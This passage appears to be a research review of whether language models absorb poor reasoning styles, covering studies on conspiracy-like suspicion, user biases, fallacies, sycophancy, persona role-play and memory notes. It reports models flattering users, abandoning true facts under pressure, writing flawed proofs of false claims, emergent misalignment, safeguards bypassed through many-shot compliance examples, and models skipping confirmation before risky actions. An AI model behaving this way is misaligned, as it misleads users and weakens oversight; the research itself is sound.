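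In one task, people and language models read two stories that hinted at a hidden connection. In one story, a surge of emails came before a decision about a promotion. In the other, business owners had stayed in the same place before prices changed. Participants rated how strongly the events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 labelled "uncertain". The models averaged 5.37 and the people 4.34. Individual models ranged from 4.14 for a small DeepSeek model to 6.24 for GPT-5.2 and 6.46 for Llama 4 Scout.

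A standard of 4 may be too strict, because suspicious timing is at least weak evidence of a connection. The comparison with people avoids that problem because people and models read the same stories. The leaning also matches models' agreement with the coincidence items in the survey, although the two studies used different models.

Mai and colleagues then changed the evidence in the stories and retested four of the models. In one version, the timing made a connection less likely. For example, the promotion decision came before the emails. In another, records showed directly that the events were connected.

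| Model | Evidence against | Ambiguous | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models were too ready to see a connection in ambiguous events, but they lowered their ratings sharply when the evidence pointed the other way. A model can therefore be quick to suspect a plot without resisting counter-evidence, even though both tendencies belong to the paranoid style that Flores describes.

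The other two tasks are harder to interpret. In one, participants read 26 statements about one animal community and 13 about another, then chose a teammate from either. Both communities had the same proportion of good acts, with 18 good and 8 bad in the larger set and 9 good and 4 bad in the smaller. People chose a teammate from the less-described community 46% of the time and the models 15%. The third task had the same structure but asked which of two companies to invest in. People chose the less-described company 40% of the time and the models 31%.

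A preference for the better-documented group is not necessarily an illusion. Under the rule used earlier for coin tosses, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance that the next act is good is 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger set and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller. But the researchers also ran a version that largely meets this objection, with 16 good and 8 bad acts in the larger set. This lowers the larger set's chance to 65.4%, slightly below the smaller set's, yet the four models tested chose the smaller group only 22% to 35% of the time. Because the difference is tiny and a cautious chooser might still prefer the group with more information, this result is weaker evidence of a reasoning error than the ratings of ambiguous events.

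Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the tendency. Their average rating for the ambiguous stories fell from about 24% above the human average to 11% above it. A reminder to consider uncertainty and avoid unsupported connections also helped. Mai and colleagues examined its effect inside three smaller models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into many separate features, some of which people can label. With the reminder, features linked to weighing evidence and considering alternative explanations became more active, while features linked to story details became less active.

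To check whether these features affected the ratings, the researchers removed the reminder and added the changes directly to the model's activations:

new activation = old activation + α × Σ (change in feature *k* × direction of feature *k*)

Here α sets the strength of the adjustment, and the sum runs over the ten features that had changed most. The average rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48 in Llama, from 5.12 to 4.04 in Gemma and from 4.14 to 3.80 in the DeepSeek model, while the quality of the answers dropped by about 5%.

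A short text in the context can change how a model judges ambiguous evidence, as the reminder did, but the reminder was an explicit instruction. A self-sealing article would have to produce the opposite change without an instruction. Researchers could look for that change in the same features. If the article made those features less active during the bus lane answer, and restoring their activity made the model accept the sales figures, that would be strong evidence of style transfer.

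The stories could also replace the bus lane question, though not in their ambiguous form. GPT-5.2 already rates the ambiguous connection at 6.24 out of 7, so an article could raise that rating only slightly. When the story includes evidence against the connection, GPT-5.2 rates it at 2.55. A model that had picked up the habit of explaining evidence away should rate that version noticeably higher.

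## Answering a user who reasons badly

In conversation, the bad argument comes from the person the model is supposed to help. Suppose a user writes that the new bus lane must have ruined the town's trade because two shops on the street have closed. Generalising from two closures is a fallacy, an argument whose reasons don't support its conclusion. The model might agree because the user said so, or because it finds the closures persuasive. Or it might reject the claim about the bus lane but then, when asked whether a school's new timetable is working, judge it by two pupils. Only the judgement about the timetable would be style transfer, because there the model reasons fallaciously itself. Most experiments with users measure agreement or persuasion, which both concern the user's claim.

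### Separating a user's bias from a user's presence

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether a user's cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) pass to the model. They used nine biases, including confirmation bias (favouring information that fits an existing belief), anchoring (staying too close to the first number one sees) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take or what it will cost). They paired each bias in the user's message with each bias in the model's decision, giving 81 combinations, and collected 300 messages for each.

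A language model wrote the messages and a jury of three models checked them. The jury kept a message only if it sounded natural, showed the intended bias clearly and did not show another bias almost as strongly. At least two of the three also had to name the bias without being told it. Each model under test then made the same decision under three conditions:

- No user turn: the model received only the decision.
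- Neutral turn: a user first wrote an unbiased message about the situation, and the model acknowledged it.
- Biased turn: the user's message showed one of the nine biases, and everything else stayed the same.

In every condition the model answered two versions of the question, one worded neutrally and one worded to bring out the bias being tested. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two answers and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are reference answers, the bias score is

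*m* = *k* × (|*a*₁ − *y*₁| − |*a*₂ − *y*₂|) / max(|*a*₁ − *y*₁|, |*a*₂ − *y*₂|)

where *k* is 1 or −1, whichever makes the biased direction positive. For instance, suppose the reference answer is 50 in both versions, and the model answers 55 to the neutral wording and 70 to the other. The distances are 5 and 20, so the fraction is (5 − 20)/20 = −0.75, and *k* = −1 turns it into a bias score of 0.75.

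Weerasekara and colleagues dropped the sign of each score and compared the average sizes. The presence effect is the change from no user turn to a neutral one, and the content effect is the change from a neutral turn to a biased one. Together they make up the total effect. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.350 with no user turn, 0.436 with a neutral turn and 0.401 with a biased turn, so

- Presence effect = 0.436 − 0.350 = 0.086
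- Content effect = 0.401 − 0.436 = −0.035
- Total effect = 0.401 − 0.350 = 0.051

The model was less biased after the biased message than after a neutral one. Without the neutral condition, the researchers would have seen only the rise of 0.051 and might have attributed it to the user's bias.

| Model | Presence effect | Content effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
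| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |
| Phi-4 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
| GPT-4o | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |

A neutral user turn raised measured bias in seven of the eight models. Biased content then lowered it in six, although Qwen's drop is small enough to be chance. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased message acts as a warning that triggers the models' trained resistance to bias, but they did not test this explanation.

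The presence effect may not come from the user's message alone. In the conditions with a user turn, the model also read its own acknowledgement and received the scenario in pieces, and either of these could have changed its answers. The score also ignores the direction of the bias, so a model that switched from a bias in one direction to an equal bias in the other would show no change. The appendix describes a different scoring method, in which the model picks one of three options worth 0, 0.5 or 1, so it is hard to interpret a score of 0.35 on its own.

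### Do matching biases reinforce each other?

If models picked up a user's particular bias, a user who anchors should increase the model's anchoring more than a user with a different bias does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the content effect averaged −0.020 when the user showed the bias being tested and −0.026 when the user showed a different one (*p* = 0.79). Weerasekara and colleagues report that matching biases didn't produce a larger effect in the other seven models either. The size of the effect varied with the bias the decision tested, but hardly at all with the bias the user had shown.

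This makes a large, general tendency to copy the user's bias unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The difference of 0.006, with a *t* value of 0.27, implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.05, which is wide compared with this model's whole content effect of −0.035. All eight models gave the same null result, which adds to the evidence against copying, but less than eight separate experiments would, because every model read the same messages.

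The average may also hide an exception for the planning fallacy. For each bias, the researchers combined the results for the eight mismatched biases to estimate the effect a matching user would have if matching made no difference. In seven of the eight models, over-optimistic users raised the model's own planning fallacy by more than this estimate, and by more than in any of the eight comparison cases. With so few comparisons, a single model would show this by chance about one time in nine, which would be weak evidence, but seven out of eight models is harder to dismiss.

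Weerasekara and colleagues point out that optimism about plans is usually implicit. The user gives a short timeline without making an extreme claim, so the model has less to react against. GPT-4o's behaviour with conspiracy excerpts fits this idea, since it deflected open dismissals of evidence more than quieter suspicion. But a user who says a job will take two weeks has also given an estimate, and the model may simply have used it.

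Of the nine biases, confirmation bias is the most relevant here because it amounts to selective use of evidence. It barely changed, whatever the user had written. This is limited evidence against transfer, because the models are well behind current ones and each read only one biased message, about the same situation as the decision. They also chose a numbered option instead of writing an argument. A model could keep choosing the same option but start explaining away objections when writing a paragraph, or do so only after twenty messages from the same user.

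### How users state their beliefs

Users also differ in how they put a belief, and this can change the model's response even when the belief stays the same. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, sorted expressions of belief into 19 types along four dimensions:

| Dimension | Types |
|---|---|
| Form | plain statement, presupposition, supposition, counterfactual, if-then conditional, command, rhetorical question |
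| Evidential basis | authority, someone else's belief, hearsay |
| Certainty | strong, weak |
| Tone | formal, informal, sarcastic, social media, child-directed, emotional, poetic |

The researchers took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "the capital of France is London", and expressed every falsehood in all 19 ways. After each version, the model answered one yes-or-no question about the false answer and one about the true answer. It counted as following the user if it said yes to London and no to Paris, and as following its own knowledge if it did the reverse. The researchers divided the number of times it followed the user by the total of both outcomes. They left out facts that a model got wrong with no prompting.

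Across 16 openly available models, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority, suppositions, emotional appeals, and formal and child-directed tones persuaded the models more often than chance would predict. Counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, weak certainty and rhetorical questions persuaded them less often. Some of these differences are sensible, since an atlas deserves more trust than the user's brother, and "might be" is a weaker claim than a plain statement. But a command or a child-directed tone adds no evidence, so the models were also responding to surface style in the user's message.

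The success of suppositions is hard to interpret. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, a model that answers yes may only be keeping to the supposition. Du and colleagues count this as following the user, but they could not tell from a yes or a no whether the model's belief had changed.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by correcting a user who only wants to be understood. In a test from *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), the user states a belief and asks whether they hold it, as in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. Nguyen and Salim tested ten openly available models on 1,000 statements, half of them false, using 18 ways of expressing the belief.

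With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", it reversed, and the models were 14 points more accurate when the statement was false. The reversal makes sense if the models were checking the facts instead of answering the question, because a user is right to doubt a false statement.

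The models' written reasoning supports this. In a sample of 9,000 answers, about 43% checked the facts. When the statement was false, those answers were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then told the models that their job was not to check facts. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81%. Telling the models to check the facts lowered it to 37%. The models could report the user's belief, but often took the question to be about whether the statement was true.

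The water experiment could have the same problem if a user supplied the self-sealing argument. A model asked whether the sales figures are convincing might think the user means "convincing to someone like me" and describe how the user would react. The experimenter should explicitly ask for the model's own assessment, and use the same wording whether the user's argument was balanced or self-sealing.

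### Changing an answer because of an argument

If a model changes its stance after a user gives reasons, it could be deferring to the user or just responding to the reasons. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) had four models rate 62 political statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with and without an argument in the prompt. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each statement. Kaur averaged the ratings over ten runs with differently worded prompts.

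| Model | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |

In six of the eight comparisons, the average moved in the direction of the argument, by as much as 1.07 points on a four-point range. The two exceptions are DeepSeek-R1, which did not become more favourable after supporting arguments, and Llama 3.2, which became less opposed after arguments against the statements. When the argument came in a second message, after Llama's first answer, Llama's average moved in the direction of the argument for both supporting and opposing arguments.

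Kaur interprets the shifts as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. But the prompt introduced these only as arguments for or against the claim, and no user endorsed them. A person with no firm opinion on a political question might also change their rating after reading a decent case for one side. A shift in stance shows sycophancy only if it is larger than the argument warrants, and Kaur had no standard for how large a shift was warranted.

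Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026) examined the user's role more directly, with four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models switched to that option more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. An unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But it made little difference whether the model believed that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, so a wish to please the reader doesn't explain much of the effect.

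Models that resisted users also resisted credible sources. In a test where half the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. For suggestions from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues also removed a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy in openly available models, which weakened the models' response to reliable corrections as well. A low rate of agreement can therefore mean that a model evaluates users' claims carefully, or only that it seldom changes its answer.

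To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs to know how much the model should change its probability. *BASIL* (2025) treats the user's belief as evidence and compares the model's new probability with the one Bayes' rule requires, much as the responsiveness measure does for the bus lane figures. This can show that a model gave a user's opinion too much weight, but not that it has learned to argue like the user.

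### Being misled by a fallacy

A fallacious argument gives a model less reason to move, so giving way to one is more clearly a mistake. LoFa, a test that Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Truth or Sophistry?*, measures how well models hold on to correct answers under such arguments. It has 1,952 factual questions and almost 19,500 arguments for wrong answers, covering ten fallacies. One argues that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. (The right answer is oxygen.)

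The model first answers the question, and the test stops if the answer is wrong. The model then sees the false claim with no argument, and the test stops if it accepts the claim. Otherwise, the model faces up to three rounds of fallacious argument and answers the question again after each. The score is the share of cases that reach this stage in which the model has not switched to the wrong answer by the end of the third round, counting "I'm not sure" as a success.

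| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 26% | 59% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 20% | 72% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77% | 29% | 80% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 67% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 87% | 80% | 93% |

These are averages across the four question sets. They differ in places from the published averages, which contain copying errors for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4. Equivocation, changing the meaning of a word partway through an argument, was by far the most effective fallacy against the Llama models, and larger models did barely better against it than smaller ones. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority. On one question set, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score by 7 to 13 points for most fallacies but lowered it by about 2 points for appeals to authority.

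To help write the arguments, the researchers had another model invent plausible but false facts, and the screening step presented the false claim without them. A model that rejected the bare claim but accepted it after a fallacious argument may therefore have been misled by the invented facts rather than the fallacy. The study did not test valid arguments built on the same facts, which would have served as a control. The differences between fallacies do suggest that the form of the argument matters, because the ten arguments for each question drew on the same pool of facts. Llama-3.1-405B kept its answer 93% of the time against circular arguments and 29% against equivocation.

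Even with that control, the score would measure only whether the model was misled. To find out whether it had picked up the fallacy, Shen and colleagues would have to ask the model to write its own argument on another topic and count the fallacies in it.

### Playing along with a false premise

A model that writes at length in support of a user's false claim may seem to have adopted the user's reasoning. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) produced many such cases by pressing models to give up five well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. The user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model cannot really know anything, and used the model's concessions against it. All eight models from October 2025 eventually endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement, usually within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors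 from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, held out much longer, but the researchers found a way to move each of them too.

These results show that such failures occur, but not how often, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any run.

After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described horizons as boundaries and the sun as circling overhead like a lamp. The model may have come to treat the claim as true and been drawing out its consequences. But Sokol and colleagues note that such elaboration is also compatible with supposition, which means reasoning from a premise without believing it. A novelist does this when working out what sunsets would look like on a flat Earth. The user in these conversations told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical, and the researchers did not count openly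 hypothetical answers, but a model could still have been pretending without saying so.

If the model is only supposing that the Earth is flat, its elaboration would also be poor evidence of style transfer. Its account of the horizon may follow quite well from that false premise, so the reasoning isn't necessarily bad.

One of the user's arguments does concern how to treat evidence. The user claims that a model cannot independently check its training data and so should be equally uncertain about every claim. No evidence could meet that standard. Some of the newer models accepted it in general terms, then applied it to particular facts and withdrew them. If such a model were next asked about the bus lane and rejected sound sales figures on the grounds that nothing can really be known, the user's standard would have carried over to a new topic. But the user had also demanded that the model apply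 the standard consistently, so the experimenter would have to test whether it carried over without that demand.

### When the model's own reasoning changes

A user's false claim can lead a model to make bad arguments for it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes earlier work in which users asked for proofs of incorrect mathematical statements, and models, including strong ones, sometimes wrote convincing but flawed proofs. The invalid steps were the models' own, since the users had supplied only a conclusion and no argument to imitate. This is therefore closer to motivated reasoning than to style transfer.

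Models also commit fallacies when no user has led them to. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave models logic problems and compared their mistakes with those that a psychological theory predicts for people. A larger share of the mistakes matched the predictions in stronger models, though this doesn't mean that stronger models make more mistakes. Testing whether models pick up fallacies from a user therefore requires a baseline with a user who reasons carefully.

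*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a conversation can change how a model judges later arguments. The study gave five Claude models a memory tool for writing notes and reading them in later sessions. In one condition, the user described a setback caused by careless feedback, such as failing an exam after being reassured that their work was fine, and complained that nobody had corrected them. In another, the user described a loss, asked for kindness and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurt. The model wrote a note, and a new session began with that note loaded.

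The new session gave the model unrelated work to assess. Without a note, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. After the complaint about careless feedback, the rate rose to 65% for Sonnet 5, 61% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. All five models also gave lower marks to fully correct mathematical proofs. After the request for kindness, three of the five overlooked significantly more fallacies, though the change was much smaller. Sonnet 4.6 missed 26%, up from 21%.

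These models changed how they judged arguments as well as what they said about a topic, and they judged differently even on subjects the user had never mentioned. The large effects in recent models suggest that their standards of scrutiny shift more easily than the small effects in the three-condition study implied. A model judge scored the comments on the arguments and may have counted a sterner tone as a claim that the argument was flawed, but the lower marks for correct proofs did not depend on a judge.

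The users, though, had said what kind of feedback they wanted rather than arguing in any particular style. An explicit rule for evaluating the user's work appeared in 92% of the notes about careless feedback. A model that loads such a note follows a rule it wrote for itself and applies it too widely. In a separate experiment on skipping confirmation before risky actions, Liang and colleagues loaded the original conversation instead of a note. This also changed later behaviour, though usually less than a note did, so the change doesn't always require a written rule.

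Researchers could adapt the design to test for style transfer. The user would pick apart a friend's good argument, or dismiss every objection to a theory as planted, without complaining about feedback or asking the model for anything. The next session would begin with that conversation instead of a note, and the model would assess a third party's sales figures. If it rejected sound figures more often than after a conversation with a careful user, it would have picked up the habit without being told to.

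## Playing a character

A conversation also gives a model clues about which character to play. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting what someone will write next requires some grasp of their beliefs, aims and temperament. Later training favours one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

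The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats this as learning from evidence. Training leaves the model with a probability for each possible version of the Assistant, and the context changes those probabilities. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

P(character | text so far) ∝ P(character) × P(text so far | character)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training makes a careful assistant 1,000 times as probable as a suspicious campaigner. If the Assistant's first reply contains a passage that the campaigner would be 50 times more likely to write, the odds drop to 20 to 1. A second such passage makes them 2.5 to 1 in favour of the campaigner. One odd passage might therefore change little, while the next might make the campaigner the more likely character. If the character includes a way of treating evidence, the campaigner's habits would then apply to the bus lane as much as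 to the water. That last step extends the account, which deals mainly with personality, beliefs and goals.

On this view, it matters who wrote the suspicious text. Someone else wrote the water article, so it is weak evidence about the Assistant reading it, though the same sentences would be much stronger evidence in the Assistant's own earlier replies. Marks and colleagues explain that a long series of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests can get round a model's safeguards because it is overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. This is another reason to expect that rewriting the article would affect a model more than reading it.

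Much of the evidence for the account comes from training. A model trained to use archaic bird names also claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people, but not when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who plants security holes is probably malicious, unless they were asked to and are only being helpful.

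The account is hard to test, though. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Few plausible characters would answer that way. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was simulating the Assistant badly. They may be right, but then few strange answers could count as evidence against the account. They also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

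### Do models believe what they say in character?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether a model that speaks as a historical figure comes to represent that figure's false beliefs as true. Its 15 personas are ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The main model is Llama 3.3 70B, and the paper repeats the central tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

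For each persona, the researchers had a model write 120 falsehoods the figure would have believed and 120 the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The two sets cover similar topics, so a model that merely became more credulous would score higher on both.

The scores came from truth probes. The researchers gave the model 800 true and 800 false statements and recorded its activations, **h**, at the last token of each. They then fitted weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

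score = **w** · **h** + *b*

was high for true statements and low for false ones. To compare models, they rescaled the scores:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

After calibration, an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. The lift is the change in a falsehood's calibrated score after the model takes on a character. Further training can change how a model encodes truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each retrained model.

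They compared five methods:

- Prompting: an instruction describes the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- In-context examples: up to 32 questions come with biographical answers in the first person, which never name the figure.
- Fine-tuning: the model trains on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training: the model learns to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character over its usual ones, then trains on self-descriptions in the character's voice.
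- Emergent misalignment: the model trains on bad medical advice and afterwards gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. No historical figure is involved.

The behavioural tests put a false claim in the model's mouth. In one, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and a model judge decided whether the model stood by the claim. In the other, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge decided whether the model reasoned from it. These are the results for Llama:

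| Method | Identifies as the character | Protection gap | Lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 100% | 0.86 | – | – | – |
| 32 in-context examples | 50.4% | 0.46 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 98.4% | 0.93 | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | – | 0.56 | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | – | – | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A dash means the measure doesn't apply or the study gives no exact figure. For emergent misalignment, the lift covers claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the last two columns cover all kinds of falsehoods. The 0.12 for character training is uncertain because the study describes it as a lift in one place and as a difference between two kinds of falsehood in another.

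Fine-tuning made the model speak as the character almost every time but barely changed how strongly it represented the character's false beliefs as true. When challenged, the model usually gave up those beliefs, often while staying in character. Fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true statements the character would have accepted, 14.2% of the falsehoods the character would have believed, and 0.5% of the falsehoods the character would have rejected.

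The model worked out a character from clues in the in-context examples. It never identified as the figure when given two biographical answers, but did so 25% of the time with ten and about half the time with 32. The rate reached 80% to 100% for famous figures and stayed at zero for obscure ones.

### Why some falsehoods keep a higher score

The protection gap is the change in score for falsehoods the figure would have believed, minus the change for falsehoods the figure would have rejected, in the probe's raw units. It can be positive even if no score rises, so it is compatible with the small lift. In one set of readings, prompting lowered the first score by 0.91 and the second by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. The score for true statements the figure would have accepted fell by 1.61, so all three kinds of statement moved towards "false", and the falsehoods the figure would have believed moved least.

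Those readings came from layer 30 of the model's 80 layers, where the probe could not distinguish true statements from false ones once they were in chat format. The gaps in the table came from layer 56, where it could, and they were positive for all 15 personas under both prompting and fine-tuning. So the evidence is stronger for the gap than for the size of each separate fall.

The model also seems to represent what the character would say separately from what is true. A second probe could tell believed falsehoods from rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003). The model could therefore use information about what Darwin would say to speak as him while barely changing its representation of what is true.

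In Llama, only part of the gap depends on the particular character. At layer 30, a set of 32 biographical answers gave a gap of 0.88, a mixture of answers from other personas gave 0.67, and encyclopaedia-style facts gave 0.33. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that biographical facts in general prime the model to favour historical views. In Qwen, only the matching biographies produced a positive gap.

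Character training went further than role-play, making Llama 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths. But the measured change in its truth representation depends heavily on the probe. At layer 56, the calibrated difference between believed and rejected falsehoods was 0.20 with a retrained probe, 0.04 with the original one, and 0.39 with the original direction and a new calibration. All three differences are positive, so some shift probably occurred, but its size is uncertain.

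Emergent misalignment comes closest to a change of style. The misaligned models defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, including falsehoods about simple facts such as capital cities, whereas the original models defended at most 3% in any category. This looks like a general reluctance to back down, though not a uniform one, since the Llama model defended 56% of the falsehoods and only 35% of true statements. Training on medical advice also raised that model's calibrated score for conspiracy theories by 0.16. The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast with role-play, because after 7,049 examples each, a model trained to speak as Ada Lovelace defended 3% of its false claims and a misaligned model defended 46%.

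For the water article, the study supports the part of the question about rejecting claims. A model can speak as someone who believes a falsehood while representing it as false, and can drop it when challenged. But the study measured belief in claims and never gave the model evidence to weigh. The instruction for Darwin described him as a careful, evidence-driven naturalist who admits uncertainty, but the study didn't test whether the model reasoned that way. The model might also retract a claim because the Darwin it is playing is modest. Modesty can't be the whole explanation, since the fine-tuned models defended true claims much more often.

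### Reasoning in character

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that a role can affect a model's reasoning. They told four models to answer as one of 19 kinds of person, defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. ChatGPT-3.5 was on average 33% less accurate when it answered as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. As a religious person, it scored 69% lower in college chemistry than as "a human", but only 11% lower in high-school world history.

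When asked directly, the same model denied that disability is related to mathematical ability. It rejected a stereotype as a claim but acted on it in a role, which resembles the pattern in question. But the denial came in a separate conversation, without the role. One of the three instructions also told the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities, so it may have been following that instruction and using a stereotype to fill in what those abilities were. And 58% of its errors as a disabled person were refusals to answer, such as saying that the problem was beyond it. Refusals lower accuracy but don't show a different way of weighing evidence. The remaining errors might, but exam scores aren't enough to determine what caused them.

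These are old models, and the effect was already less widespread in the strongest of them. GPT-4-Turbo did significantly worse on at least one set of questions for 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5.

Studies of motivated reasoning test more directly how a speaker handles arguments. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American political studies with ten models and no assigned persona. In the first original study, people read about an energy law and each party's position on it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion did not. In the second, politicised information lowered people's support for fracking and carbon nanotubes, and warnings or corrections restored it. The other two varied how polarised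 the parties were on subjects such as oil drilling and tax cuts, and asked people to rate the arguments as well as the policy.

Pate and colleagues compared models' and people's average support in each condition using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rank the conditions in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The models' rankings generally did not match people's. The values ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only 3 of 22 were positive and statistically significant.

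That doesn't show that they reasoned impartially. A reminder to justify one's party affiliation can hardly create a directional goal in a model that belongs to no party. (The researchers compared the models with Democrats because most models lean left.) The test is also weak at detecting moderate agreement, since the first study has only 14 comparisons and tau would have to reach about 0.4 to be significant. And 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study are missing, including all four for Claude 4.5 Haiku, because the models declined to answer too often.

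A more informative result about how models use reasons comes from two of the studies, in which participants rated the arguments for and against a policy as well as the policy itself. People's support closely followed their ratings of the arguments, with a tau of 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. For the models, tau ranged from 0.19 to 0.77, so a model could rate the arguments for a policy as stronger without supporting the policy more.

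Giving models demographic personas in the second study did not make them behave like people either. Pate and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Dash and colleagues, who reported human-like motivated reasoning in models with assigned personas, and with a study of models that summarised legal material in an assigned role. Whether a persona leads to motivated reasoning may depend on the persona, the task and the measure used. Pate and colleagues recorded only numerical ratings in the main comparison, so they could have missed slanted arguments.

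### Asking for an open mind

Sometimes a user wants a model to take up a style. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave three models a written belief, a strength for it from 1 to 5, and a level of open-mindedness from 1 to 5. They describe the intended effect of an argument as

new strength = old strength + λ × force of the argument

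where λ runs from 0 for a closed mind to 1 for an open one. An argument with a force of −4 would lower a belief of strength 5 to 4 if λ is 0.25, and to 1 if λ is 1. The models didn't calculate this. They read the argument and reported whether their belief had changed, or how strong it now was.

The researchers used 46 ethical cases about professional conduct, each with an argument that had won a debate and one that had lost. Models told to be more open-minded changed their beliefs more often, both when a winning argument challenged a losing position and when a losing argument challenged a winning one. The instruction thus affected how they responded to arguments, which is closer to an epistemic style than a change of tone would be. But it made them readier to change their beliefs in either direction, as the equation implies, which isn't the same as judging arguments well. A good open-minded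 reader should change their beliefs much more for a strong argument than for a weak one.

Models' self-reports poorly predicted their behavior. On a personality questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, GPT-4o-mini's open-mindedness rose from 8 at the lowest setting to about 53 at the highest. Yet when it debated the ethical cases at the highest setting against one to four opponents, it changed its belief in fewer than 1% of them. Phi-4, with a similar questionnaire score of 56, changed its belief in 31% to 47%.

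The strength of belief stated in a model's prompt also affected how persuasive it was when arguing the same side. One model tried to talk another out of a position over four rounds. Persuaders were more persuasive when their prompt said they believed their own case at strength 5 than at strength 1. When the stated belief contradicted the case they were arguing, a stronger belief made them less persuasive in two of the three models. The study measured only the listener's belief, so it doesn't show whether the persuader also chose different evidence.

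### Drifting away from the Assistant

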